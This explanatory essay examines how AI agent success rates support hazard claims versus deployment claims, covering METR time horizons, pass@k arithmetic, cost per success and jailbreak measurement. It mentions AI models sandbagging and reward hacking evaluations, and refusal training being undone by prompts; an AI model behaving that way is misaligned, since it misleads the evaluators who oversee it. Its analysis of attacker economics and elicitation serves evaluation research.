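# Occasional or dependable success: the different standards for AI risk claims and deployment claims

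## Success rates and the two claims drawn from them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, and searching the web. Developers and outside evaluators measure what an agent can do by giving it tasks and counting how often it finishes them. People then use these success rates to judge whether the agent could help cause severe harm and whether it can do a job with nobody checking its work.

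In a hypothetical test, a laboratory asks an AI agent to find a flaw in a company's network software and write a program that exploits it, which would take a skilled engineer about eleven hours. The agent succeeds in three of ten attempts. The laboratory's safety team reports that the agent can do the task and asks for restrictions on who may use it. The operations team, which had hoped to use the agent for the laboratory's own security testing, reports that nobody can trust it with the task. Both teams accept the count, and any disagreement between them is about what three successes in ten are enough for.

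### Attempts, tasks and elicitation

An attempt, or run, is one try by an AI system at one task. It ends when the system succeeds, fails or reaches a set limit, usually on time or on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Attempts are independent, meaning that nothing carries over from one to the next.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running page of measurements from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. By that definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a thousand one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

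The scaffold is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools and runs the loop in which the model chooses an action and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. The same model can do better in one scaffold than in another, so a score describes the model and scaffold together.

A success rate also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, budget and tuning that testers use to bring out the best a model can do. METR's staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks, then run the agent on a separate, larger test set. The effort varies a good deal between models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's best-known measure, Kwa, West and colleagues worked for two to three engineer-weeks on each of two models and made at most minor changes for the rest. They found that good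 elicitation can make a very large difference, and they described their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do.

A model can score low for reasons other than lack of skill. It may refuse the request or deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. So "3 in 10" means only that this model, in this scaffold and with this much effort spent on it, finished the task in three of ten attempts.

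### From attempts to a success rate

For a single task, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, here 3 divided by 10, or 30%. Many tests produce a score on a scale, so the testers must pick a passing mark. Kwa and colleagues chose marks meant to represent human performance. For a group of eight-hour machine-learning research tasks, the mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, so an agent that scored just below that average was counted as failing, as was one that produced nothing. METR's reviewers also look for reward hacks, in which the agent passes by exploiting the scoring without doing the work, and they re-score attempts where necessary.

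A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, and its success rate is an average over all of them, which doesn't show how the successes are distributed. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. One agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts at every task, while another always completes the same three tasks and never completes the other seven. Both score 30%, but only the second can be depended on for any of the tasks. Real agents mix the two patterns, and METR says its own figures reflect something in between. A 30% success rate is therefore incomplete without knowing whether it refers to one task or to many.

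Benchmarks often contain families of near-identical tasks, and a large family would dominate an unweighted mean. Kwa and colleagues weight each task by the inverse square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine counts as three tasks.

### Hazard claims and readiness claims

The safety team in the example made a hazard claim, a statement that a system has, or lacks, a capability that could cause severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the usual list of such capabilities, which covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the automation of sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. Several developers have written safety frameworks that set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's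 own rules call for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with only basic technical training who want to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

Assessors have several ways to find out whether a model has reached such a level. They can compare its scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe to release. They can test for one skill that experts regard as the bottleneck in a threat, such as laboratory technique for a novice trying to make a biological weapon. Or they can have novices work through a simulation of the threat's core steps with and without the model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. The resulting rate is for people using a model, whereas the rate from the invented laboratory was for an agent working alone.

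Developers use hazard claims to decide what protection a model needs. If the model has the dangerous capability, the developer adds safeguards, tightens security, restricts release or orders further assessment. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some frameworks also include a second judgement of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. A claim that the model lacks the capability is also a hazard claim, and it can matter a great deal because the developer can then release the model without those measures.

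The operations team made a negative readiness claim. A readiness claim is a statement that a system can be trusted to do a kind of work without a person checking each result. If people accept the claim, they use the agent's output directly; otherwise, a person keeps reading every result or does the work.

An agent can be ready for one kind of work and not another, so a broad average can mislead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate was 35%, up from 13%. By type of work, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. This breakdown would be far more useful than the 46% figure to a manager at OpenAI deciding what to leave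 to an agent. OpenAI does not claim readiness based on these figures, and it describes people as still a core part of the research loop.

### The time horizon

Success rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because 30% on a hard set of tasks may show more ability than 90% on an easy one. METR addresses this by estimating an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

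Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging in length from about a second to about 30 hours. They hired skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience and recorded more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, which a single very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable times.

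These choices affect the results somewhat. In a January note on the measure's limits, written by one of the paper's main authors, METR (2026) calculates that using the ordinary average would have made the estimated task lengths about 25% longer. METR also acknowledges that dropping people's failed attempts probably makes the tasks look shorter than they are.

Next come the agents. Each one attempts each task several times, about eight in the original paper and six on METR's current page, and every attempt ends as a success or a failure. The researchers then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

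p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure finds h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%, which is h × e^(−1.386/β) with natural logarithms.

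Suppose, for illustration, that h is four hours and β is 0.86. The predicted success rate is then about 77% on a one-hour task, 50% at four hours and 30% at eleven hours, which matches the agent with three successes in ten. The rate reaches 80% at about 48 minutes, so the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. This gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. The same agent can therefore be correctly described as having a four-hour horizon at 50% success and a 48-minute horizon at 80%.

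A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A four-hour horizon also doesn't justify delegating every task that takes less than four hours. The human times are for a capable newcomer, such as a freshly hired contractor who has never seen the project, and a person who knows the code well would often be much quicker. The tasks come mostly from software and research, so a four-hour horizon on them implies little about four hours of legal work.

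The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very hard tasks affect the whole fit. The January note points out that an agent that improves on these tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, because the better results flatten the fitted slope. To that extent, the 80% horizon is an estimate from a curve fitted to all the tasks, not a separate measurement of dependable work. Kwa and colleagues thought their set of tasks was too small to measure horizons at very high success rates, such as 95%.

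METR has had to keep enlarging the set because agents now finish most of its tasks. METR (2026) announced a larger version at the end of January, with 228 tasks according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), an outside statistical study. Results still became more sensitive to analytical choices as fewer unsolved tasks remained. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the fitting had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and it warns on its running page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further revision in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon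 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The asymmetry thesis

The two teams in the invented laboratory can both be right if their claims call for different standards of success. Under the asymmetry thesis, occasional success is enough to treat a hazardous capability as present, but letting a system work unsupervised requires dependable success.

The thesis that occasional success is enough for a risk claim, while a deployment claim requires dependable success, gets much of its appeal from repetition. The more attempts an agent makes, the more likely it is to succeed at least once and the less likely it is to succeed every time. A reader can doubt either half of the thesis without doubting the other. Someone who accepts that an attacker needs only one success may still ask how many tries the attacker gets and whether the attacker can tell which one worked. Accepting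 that unsupervised work needs dependable success also leaves open how dependable it must be and whether easy checking could replace it.

The other question is whether developers apply the thesis consistently. The same company often makes hazard claims and readiness claims about the same model, sometimes in documents it publishes on the same day. It has a commercial interest in the model looking both safe enough to release and capable enough to buy. It could apply the thesis in both kinds of document, or it could call three successes in ten a failure on a dangerous task and a promising result on a commercial one.

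## What it means to say that a system can do something

The safety and operations teams in the invented laboratory disagree partly over what "can" means. Philosophers have argued for decades about how much success the word implies, and several of their examples also apply to success rates.

### The missed putt and the lucky throw

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin took up the question in "Ifs and Cans", a 1956 lecture that also appears in his *Philosophical Papers* (1961). He opened by asking whether "cans" are "constitutionally iffy" (quoted in Chopra 2020, *Desire and Capacity*). He meant whether "I can" always leaves out an "if", usually taken to be "if I try". On what philosophers call the conditional analysis, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried.

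Austin described a golfer who misses a very short putt and is furious with himself because he could have holed it. The golfer means that he could have holed it on the green as it was. He doesn't mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try, or if the green had been better. Austin accepted the golfer's claim. He thought that human abilities sometimes fail, so one miss doesn't show that the golfer lacked the ability.

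According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), defenders of the conditional analysis can reply that it covers only specific ability, which is what a person is in a position to do at a given moment. On this view, the golfer lacked the specific ability when he missed but kept the general ability to sink such putts, just as a trained tennis player keeps her general ability to serve when she is miles from a court. This may save the definition, but it doesn't help people who test AI agents, because they want to know about an agent's general ability, not whether it was able to succeed on a particular attempt.

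Keith Lehrer gave the opposite counterexample, in which the conditional is true but the person lacks the ability. He imagined someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If this person chose to take one from a bowl, he would succeed, but he can't bring himself to touch one.

Later philosophers tried to repair the analysis by treating an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, but Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that some of the old problems come back. Jaster (2020) holds that a person is able to do something if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. On this view, the golfer can sink short putts because he sinks most of them. This proportion is close to a success rate, and neither one specifies how high it must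 be to count as an ability.

An example from Anthony Kenny shows why some such proportion seems necessary. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime and be unable to do it again, so Kenny concluded that doing something doesn't prove that one has the ability to do it. Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. In the simple sense, people are able to do whatever they do, so someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. Intentional ability requires some control over the result, but how much is disputed and may be a matter of degree.

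The die matters for hazard claims because a person who needs one six and can roll all afternoon will get it without any control over the die. Kenny's second example fits even better. Given a pack of cards, he can pick out on request a card that is either red or black, but he can't pick out a red one on request, or a black one. Similarly, if an agent gets into one in every fifty company networks it tries, and nobody can predict which, it can break into one of the fifty, but not into any particular one on request. That is enough for a thief who would accept any of the companies, but not for one who is after a specific company.

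### A definition for models

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have adapted the conditional analysis to machine-learning models. They think reliable success should count as better evidence of a capability than isolated success. They also want the analysis to allow that a model can keep a capability it fails to show in a particular test, just as a person who can spot forged vases keeps that skill in a badly lit room. Finally, they want it to exclude coincidental success. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model's correct answer doesn't show whether it can add.

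Harding and Sharadin define what a model can do in terms of background conditions, which include the prompt, the sampling settings and the scaffold. A model can do a task if, under some set of these conditions, it reliably succeeds across many instances of the task whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was aimed at the task. They call this aiming "trying" as shorthand, and don't claim that models have intentions. Trying is narrower than making an attempt, since a run in which the agent refuses the request counts as an attempt even though the agent has not tried.

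Harding and Sharadin propose a practical test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when testers alter something in the input that matters to the task, and stay the same when they alter something that doesn't. A model that is adding will give a new answer when 24 replaces 23, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that always answers 57 fails the first check. To assess a capability, testers run many instances of the task under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that don't count as tries, and measure the success rate among the rest under the conditions that suit the model best. Harding and Sharadin admit that the test is coarse. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, and it isn't always clear how much rewording is enough to rule out a memorised answer.

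The definition gives a sensible account of refusals. Developers commonly train models to decline harmful requests by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model tries, not how well it does when it tries, since a little further training or a cleverly worded prompt can undo the effect. If the training worked perfectly, the model would be like Lehrer's man with the sweets, who would succeed if he tried but can never try. They concede that this case is awkward for their definition and suggest an amendment. For a hazard claim, though, what matters is whether somebody else can remove the aversion, and people have often done so with models.

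### Two successes in a hundred

If an agent attempts the same task a hundred times and succeeds twice, does it lack the capability, or does it have the capability but rarely show it?

Suppose an agent completes a task in 2 of 100 runs. On Harding and Sharadin's account, nobody can say whether it can do the task until the testers have separated the runs in which it tried from those in which it refused. If it refused 97 times and succeeded in two of its three tries, its success rate when it tries is 67%, and the 2% mostly reflects refusals, although three tries are too few to support much of a claim. If it tried all 100 times, it was unreliable in that set-up, and the testers should look for a better one. If no set-up can produce a rate above 2%, the model lacks the capability on any ordinary reading of "reliably". Harding and Sharadin add, however, that the reliability required depends on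 the capability, and that with a harmful one, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned about any situation in which the model does it. This is compatible with the asymmetry thesis, but it is not an argument for it.

In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking skills of AI models, argues that repeated failure in a person often indicates a lack of skill, whereas a model "may already have the capability but express it inconsistently". The firm would treat a challenge that a model solved in 1.7% of attempts as practically solved, because the cost of repeating the attempts was manageable.

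*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, also from Irregular, recommends another method. Testers plot the success rate against task difficulty and define the capability level as the difficulty at which the curve falls to a preset rate (10% in the firm's example). With that threshold, tasks at a difficulty where an agent succeeds 2% of the time are above its capability level. The two essays have different purposes, since the preset rate gives one number for an overall assessment and the other measure concerns what an attacker would have to spend. Still, a reader could apply the two methods to the same result and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can do the task.

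Saying that a model has a capability but expresses it inconsistently implies a reason for its failures, which a 2% success rate alone can't establish. If the model has the skill and only fails to express it reliably, then a better prompt, more time, a missing tool, a modest amount of extra training or some other change should improve the rate. If testers try all of these and the rate stays at 2%, "expresses it inconsistently" means only "succeeds 2% of the time". The model could still be dangerous at that rate, but the danger would come from repeated attempts, not from a hidden competence that someone might bring out.

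### What a low rate can hide

The two successes might be a fluke or the product of an unintended shortcut. They might also come from a real skill that the agent applies unevenly, or one that it has for only some versions of the task. These explanations call for different hazard claims, and testers can usually tell them apart by looking at more than the total number of successes.

Pure luck is the easiest to check, because for many tasks one can calculate how often it would succeed. If the answer is one of fifty options, blind guessing scores 2%, so a score of 2% is no evidence of ability. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for a working exploit. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every token at random, which could in principle produce any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would write a given program of a hundred tokens about once in 10^470 attempts. Many different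 programs might work, but far too few to make success by chance likely. So an agent that writes two working exploits in a hundred attempts, unlike Kenny's darts player, has not succeeded by pure luck. It may have been partly lucky, for instance in which of fifty files it opened first, and skilled in what it did next.

Shortcuts are the more likely worry. For example, testers might want an agent to break an encryption scheme, but it finds the key in a file they forgot to delete. Someone who reads the records of the successful attempts will probably notice this, and if there were two successes, there are only two records to read. The testers can then delete the file and run the task again. Researchers found that BERT, an early language model from Google, also relied on a shortcut. It did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by assuming that it does when the two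 share many words. When the researchers wrote examples in which this assumption gives the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped.

A success that relies on a shortcut can still be evidence of risk. A shortcut that exists only in the test shows nothing about what the agent could do outside it. But people do leave keys exposed on real networks, and an agent that looks for them has a skill useful to attackers, even if finding one is no evidence that the agent can break encryption.

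The pattern of an agent's failures can show whether its skill is uneven. Suppose that a task has ten steps and that an agent gets each one right 68% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the task in about 2% of attempts, but its failures are scattered across the steps, and there is no step it can't do. Raising its success rate on each step to 80% would raise the overall rate to about 11%, and raising it to 90% would give about 35%. A second agent that always completes nine steps and gets the tenth right one time in fifty also scores 2%, but all its failures occur at the tenth step, and improving it at the other nine wouldn't raise its score. Irregular's phrase fits the first agent well, but applying it to the second is at best a guess.

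To find out whether the skill is confined to some versions of the task, testers need several versions and many attempts at each. With twenty versions and fifty attempts at each, an overall rate of 2% means twenty successes. If the agent were equally good at every version, it would succeed about once per version, and chance alone would leave around seven of the twenty with no successes. If all twenty successes fall on one version, the agent succeeds 40% of the time there and has failed all 950 attempts elsewhere. Philosophers call an ability local if a person can exercise it in only a narrow range of circumstances, like a tennis player who can serve only on a good court with no wind. Memorisation is an extreme case. Harding and Sharadin would say that a model that has memorised the answers lacks the general ability, but has a specific one in any setting where it never meets a new question.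 A local skill can be a serious hazard if the circumstances are common. For example, an agent that can exploit only one old flaw is dangerous for as long as many people run the software that contains it.

### What a hazard claim should state

Some of the disagreement is only about the word "can". Two people may agree on the success rate, the set-up, where the successes occurred and why the other attempts failed, and still disagree over whether the agent "can" do the task, even though they would expect the same results from the next hundred attempts. But people who argue about "can" often expect different results. For example, one thinks that better tools would raise the success rate from 2% to 30%, or that the result will carry over to real networks, and the other doubts it. More testing can settle that kind of disagreement, but a definition of "can" will not.

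A hazard claim is therefore better stated as "a person with these skills and resources could get the system to produce X with effort Y". The claim is then about what a person can do with the model, where the harm begins, rather than what the model can do alone. Harding and Sharadin make this distinction, pointing out that inexperienced programmers might be able to make malicious software with a model that can't make it by itself. The effort of getting around refusals counts as part of Y. Harding and Sharadin similarly propose that the amount of extra training needed to bring out a capability could measure how hard it is to elicit. The claim also doesn't require agreement on how often a system must succeed before it counts as able to do something.

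Instead of saying that the system cannot do something, testers would report what they tried and how much they spent without a success, as Irregular also asks evaluators to do. This claim is weaker, but testers can defend it.

The average number of attempts per success is only as reliable as the testers' explanation of why the agent succeeds only sometimes. The agent with twenty successes in a thousand attempts averages fifty attempts per success. If all the successes fell on one of the twenty versions of X, that average describes none of them, because an attacker facing the easy version would need two or three attempts and an attacker facing any other might never succeed. Testers who report attempts per success have to say which version of X the figure applies to.

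A claim that a system is ready for deployment can't be expressed as a cost per success. A manager who gives an agent a task wants that particular task done, and a cost per success indicates only how many failures to expect before a success.

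## Why occasional success can be enough to treat a hazard as present

Many attackers are less particular than a manager who wants one task done. Any of a large number of successes would serve them, and they can put up with the failures in between. People who treat a low success rate as a sign of danger rely on this difference, and their argument has five premises:

- Attempts are cheap.
- A failed attempt costs the attacker little and leaves the target open.
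- The attacker can recognise a success.
- One success is enough to do the harm.
- The measured success rate is a floor, because someone else may get more out of the same model than the testers did.

If all five premises are true, an agent that succeeds in 2% of its attempts is nearly as dangerous as one that always succeeds, though it is slower and more expensive to use. For some hazards, at least one premise is false, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

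### The chance of at least one success

Suppose an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, so that it fails in a share 1 − p. If every attempt has the same chance and no attempt affects another, the chance of two failures in a row is (1 − p)², and the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds. The at-least-once rate, which evaluators often write as pass@k, is therefore

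1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds in 2% of attempts has a 0.98^100, or about 13%, chance of failing 100 times in a row, so it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 64% | 87% | over 99.9% |
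| 10% | 41% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If an agent has any chance of succeeding on each attempt, enough attempts make at least one success almost certain. "It would succeed eventually" is therefore true of almost any agent and is little help in judging risk. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a published comparison on these grounds. The comparison reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two ways of getting a chat model to comply with harmful requests, but the first method had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

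Evaluators should base the number of attempts on an estimate of what a particular attacker could manage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety testing, recommends that they fix this number before testing, since otherwise they can pick whichever number gives the result they want. It also recommends reporting the single-attempt success rate alongside the cumulative one.

### When attempts are not independent

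The formula requires every attempt to have the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others. A rate averaged over many targets often doesn't meet this condition. Suppose an agent succeeds in 4% of attempts against half of all targets and never succeeds against the rest. Its average is still 2%, but an attacker who picks one target at random and tries it 100 times has about a 49% chance of getting in, not the 87% the formula gives. For a given average, the more than one attempt an attacker makes on a randomly chosen target is less likely to succeed overall if success rates vary between targets.

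It doesn't matter that success rates vary across targets if the attacker doesn't care which one he succeeds against. If he makes one attempt at each of 100 randomly chosen targets, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, so he has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect when they gave a chat model 100 harmful requests under 49 settings, trying each request 49 times per setting. The average success rate for a single try stayed at around 20% in all but the most extreme settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries varied considerably, because in some settings more requests had a small chance of working instead of practically none. Two models with the same average single-try success rate can therefore carry different risks.

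*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, reports results for three models that made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. One model failed all eight attempts on five tasks, another on six and the third on eight. A ninth attempt at those tasks might succeed, but nobody can calculate the chance from the average success rate on the other tasks. The model that solved the most tasks at least once (20) solved only one every time, while the model that solved the fewest at least once (17) solved six every time.

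Testers start every attempt afresh, but an attacker can learn from each failure and use that in the next try. Suppose the chance of success starts at 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure. After 50 attempts, the at-least-once rate is about 90%, against 64% without the learning. *EvalSafetyGap* distinguishes near-identical repeats, independent tries and adaptive attacks because the at-least-once rate rises differently with the number of attempts in each case. It rises little with near-identical repeats and can rise much faster when the attacker adapts.

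### What a success costs

The number of attempts an attacker can make depends mostly on the cost of each one, so Irregular proposes that evaluators report the expected cost per success, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. In Irregular's tests of a leading model, the model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at a cryptography challenge, at an average of $3.81 each, which comes to $224 per success. On a network challenge it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, which comes to $965 per success.

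Irregular would call both challenges practically solved because many criminals could afford either sum. The firm sells evaluations, so it gains if people take low scores seriously and pay for longer tests, but its arithmetic is easy to check. Irregular gives the success rates without the number of attempts. The 4.16% rate could come from a single success in 24 attempts, in which case $965 is a rough guess.

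The expected cost is an average, so an attacker with only that much money may well fail. At a success rate of 1.7%, one success takes 59 attempts on average, but the chance of succeeding within 59 attempts is about 64%. A 95% chance would take 175 attempts, or about $670. For the network challenge, it would take 71 attempts and about $2,850. As a rule, a 95% chance of success costs about three times the expected cost. The extra cost makes little difference to most of the attackers Irregular has in mind.

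An attacker might also spend less than the testers did. Successful attempts at the network challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed attempts run to the limit. If every success came within the first $10 of spending, an attacker who abandoned each attempt at $10 would pay about $240 per success instead of $965. The testers' cut-off therefore affects the measured cost as well as the success rate, and Irregular recommends setting it by what the relevant attackers could afford.

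Because the measure depends on price, a hazard can grow while the success rate stays the same. If a new model is no better at a task but a hundred times cheaper to run, an attack that would have cost $100,000 costs $1,000, and Irregular counts that as a real change in risk. Irregular suggests that evaluators publish token counts as well as dollar costs, so that readers can update the figure when prices fall. A well-equipped group may also pay less per attempt than the testers did, while an amateur who can't reproduce the testers' set-up will pay more.

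*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which measures security agents by cost, found that success rose with the money and tokens spent on each task in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but not in BOTS v1, a test of defensive investigation. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scored highest on BOTS v1 with roughly a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek models used.

### Capability at a preset low rate

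Irregular's other proposal, to measure a system's capability level at a preset success rate such as 10%, also depends on repetition. At 10%, an attacker needs ten attempts per success on average, and 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. The choice of rate strongly affects how capable a system appears. The agent in the earlier time-horizon example, which had an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, would have a 10% horizon of about 51 hours, though that figure is far out on the curve's tail, where the fit is weakest.

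Irregular uses the level as one input to a risk assessment. Assessors separately work out which combinations of skills would be enough for a given kind of attack, and a system poses that risk if it has any one of them. They can set a rate other than 10% if they consider it more reasonable.

A fixed success rate has two weaknesses as a test of danger. First, it ignores cost. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time at ten cents an attempt costs $5 per success, while one that succeeds 10% of the time at $100 an attempt costs $1,000, yet only the second meets a 10% threshold. Second, the rate is an average over many challenges, so it doesn't show whether the agent has any chance at a particular one. A fixed rate is convenient for comparing models, but the cost per success on a specific task is closer to what an attacker would care about.

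### The measured rate as a floor

Testers measure a success rate with their own scaffold, budget and skill, and an attacker may have better ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A success shows that the model can do at least that much, but a failure is much weaker evidence because more training, better tools or a new way of using the model might turn it into a success. Nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete.

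As an example, they cite GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited only 5% of the flaws in one category when researchers first tested it. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% with one attempt at each flaw and 100% with several. Most of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than from repeated attempts. If the first testers had used their 5% result to calculate the chance of at least one success in several attempts, they would still have badly underestimated the model on many individual flaws.

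A limited token budget can also make an agent look weaker than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed one of AISI's simulated networks until the institute allowed at least 30 million tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, agents solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some took 50 million. A score of zero may therefore mean only that the testers stopped early. Irregular, which worked with AISI on some of this research, says a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of effort is very different from one abandoned after $2. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* recommends large token budgets for testing recent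 models.

In some cases, though, a larger token budget makes no difference. In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model often reached its token limit, especially on Cybench. The testers raised the limit, but its success rate did not change. The model's ability was the constraint, so an attacker with the same scaffold would have gained nothing by using more tokens.

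The floor also applies only to the task tested. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned browser flaws into working exploits in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72.4%. The flaws were already known, and Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences, so 72.4% is not a floor on the model's success against the browser people actually use. Anthropic also designed and ran the test, and nobody has independently replicated it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a skill shown in one setting may not carry over to another, although they stress that real conditions might bring out more ability than a test does.

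Professional testers often have advantages that an amateur lacks, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, so their success rate may be closer to a ceiling than a floor on what the amateur could achieve. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of misuse, provided that they are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They think that current evaluations fall short of this, and that evaluators would struggle to match a state's resources. It is therefore safest to treat the testers' rate as a floor when the attacker is at least as skilled and well funded as they are.

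Another reason to worry about a success rate near zero is that the next model may do far better. On the same Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded in 2 of 250 attempts (0.8%), and the later model's success rate was about ninety times as high. But this concerns the future model, and it doesn't make the earlier one more dangerous than its own score and cost imply. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can reliably forecast such jumps.

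### Recognising the success

Repeated attempts help attackers only if they can tell which one worked. For many cyber tasks this is easy, because the attack program either gives access or doesn't. According to the joint testing exercise, pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, may be the more suitable measure when a single success completes the task.

An imperfect check may be good enough to pick out a successful response. In the chat-model study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, an automatic scorer chose the best of the 392 responses to each request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this did only modestly worse than an ideal choice, in which the final judge of success also picked the response.

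The check matters more as successes become rarer. Suppose a checker accepts every real success and wrongly accepts 1% of failures. If the agent succeeds in 2% of attempts, about two thirds of the accepted results are real. If it succeeds in 0.1%, only about 9% are real, and the attacker has to sort through ten or so accepted results to find a good one. When trying out a result is expensive or dangerous, this sorting can be a greater burden than making all the attempts. Testers face the same problem. If their automatic judge wrongly passes 1% of failures, an agent with no ability at all has a 63% chance of at least one falsely recorded success in 100 attempts. Someone therefore needs to read the records marked as successes before anyone reports an at-least-once rate.

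### Targets that close after a failure

Irregular bases its argument on an attacker with limited resources who goes after many systems, can attack any of them more than once and faces little punishment for failing. Defenders in this scenario have to find the real threats among harmless traffic and failed attempts, and thorough monitoring may cost them more than the attacks cost the attacker.

Irregular concedes that this reasoning doesn't apply to every attacker. A state-backed group may target one specific live system, and a failed attempt could alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system or close that route for good. It could also have legal or political consequences. In such cases, the firm says, a high chance of success within a few attempts may matter more than cost.

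A little arithmetic shows how quickly monitoring can defeat repetition. Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance d of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. If he continues until he either gets in or loses access, his overall chance of success is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the attacker gets in about 67% of the time when one failure in a hundred raises the alarm, 17% when one in ten does, and 2% when every failure does. In the last case retrying doesn't help him, so he needs a dependable agent as much as the manager does.

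This exception is narrower than it looks. An attacker who can make most of his attempts out of the defenders' sight can fail as often as he likes and approach the real target only with something that works. An alarm at one company also doesn't protect others unless the companies share information. Irregular adds that skilled groups already carry out targeted attacks, and that the larger change would be complex attacks at scale by people who could not previously manage them. If so, AI adds the most in the cases where repetition works best.

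### Slow work in the laboratory

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a capability is dangerous only in relation to a particular person or group and the obstacles that remain for them. Cyberattacks take place entirely online, so an agent can complete much of the work. Harm in biology also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. An attempt can take days, and software can't shorten the time that cells need to grow.

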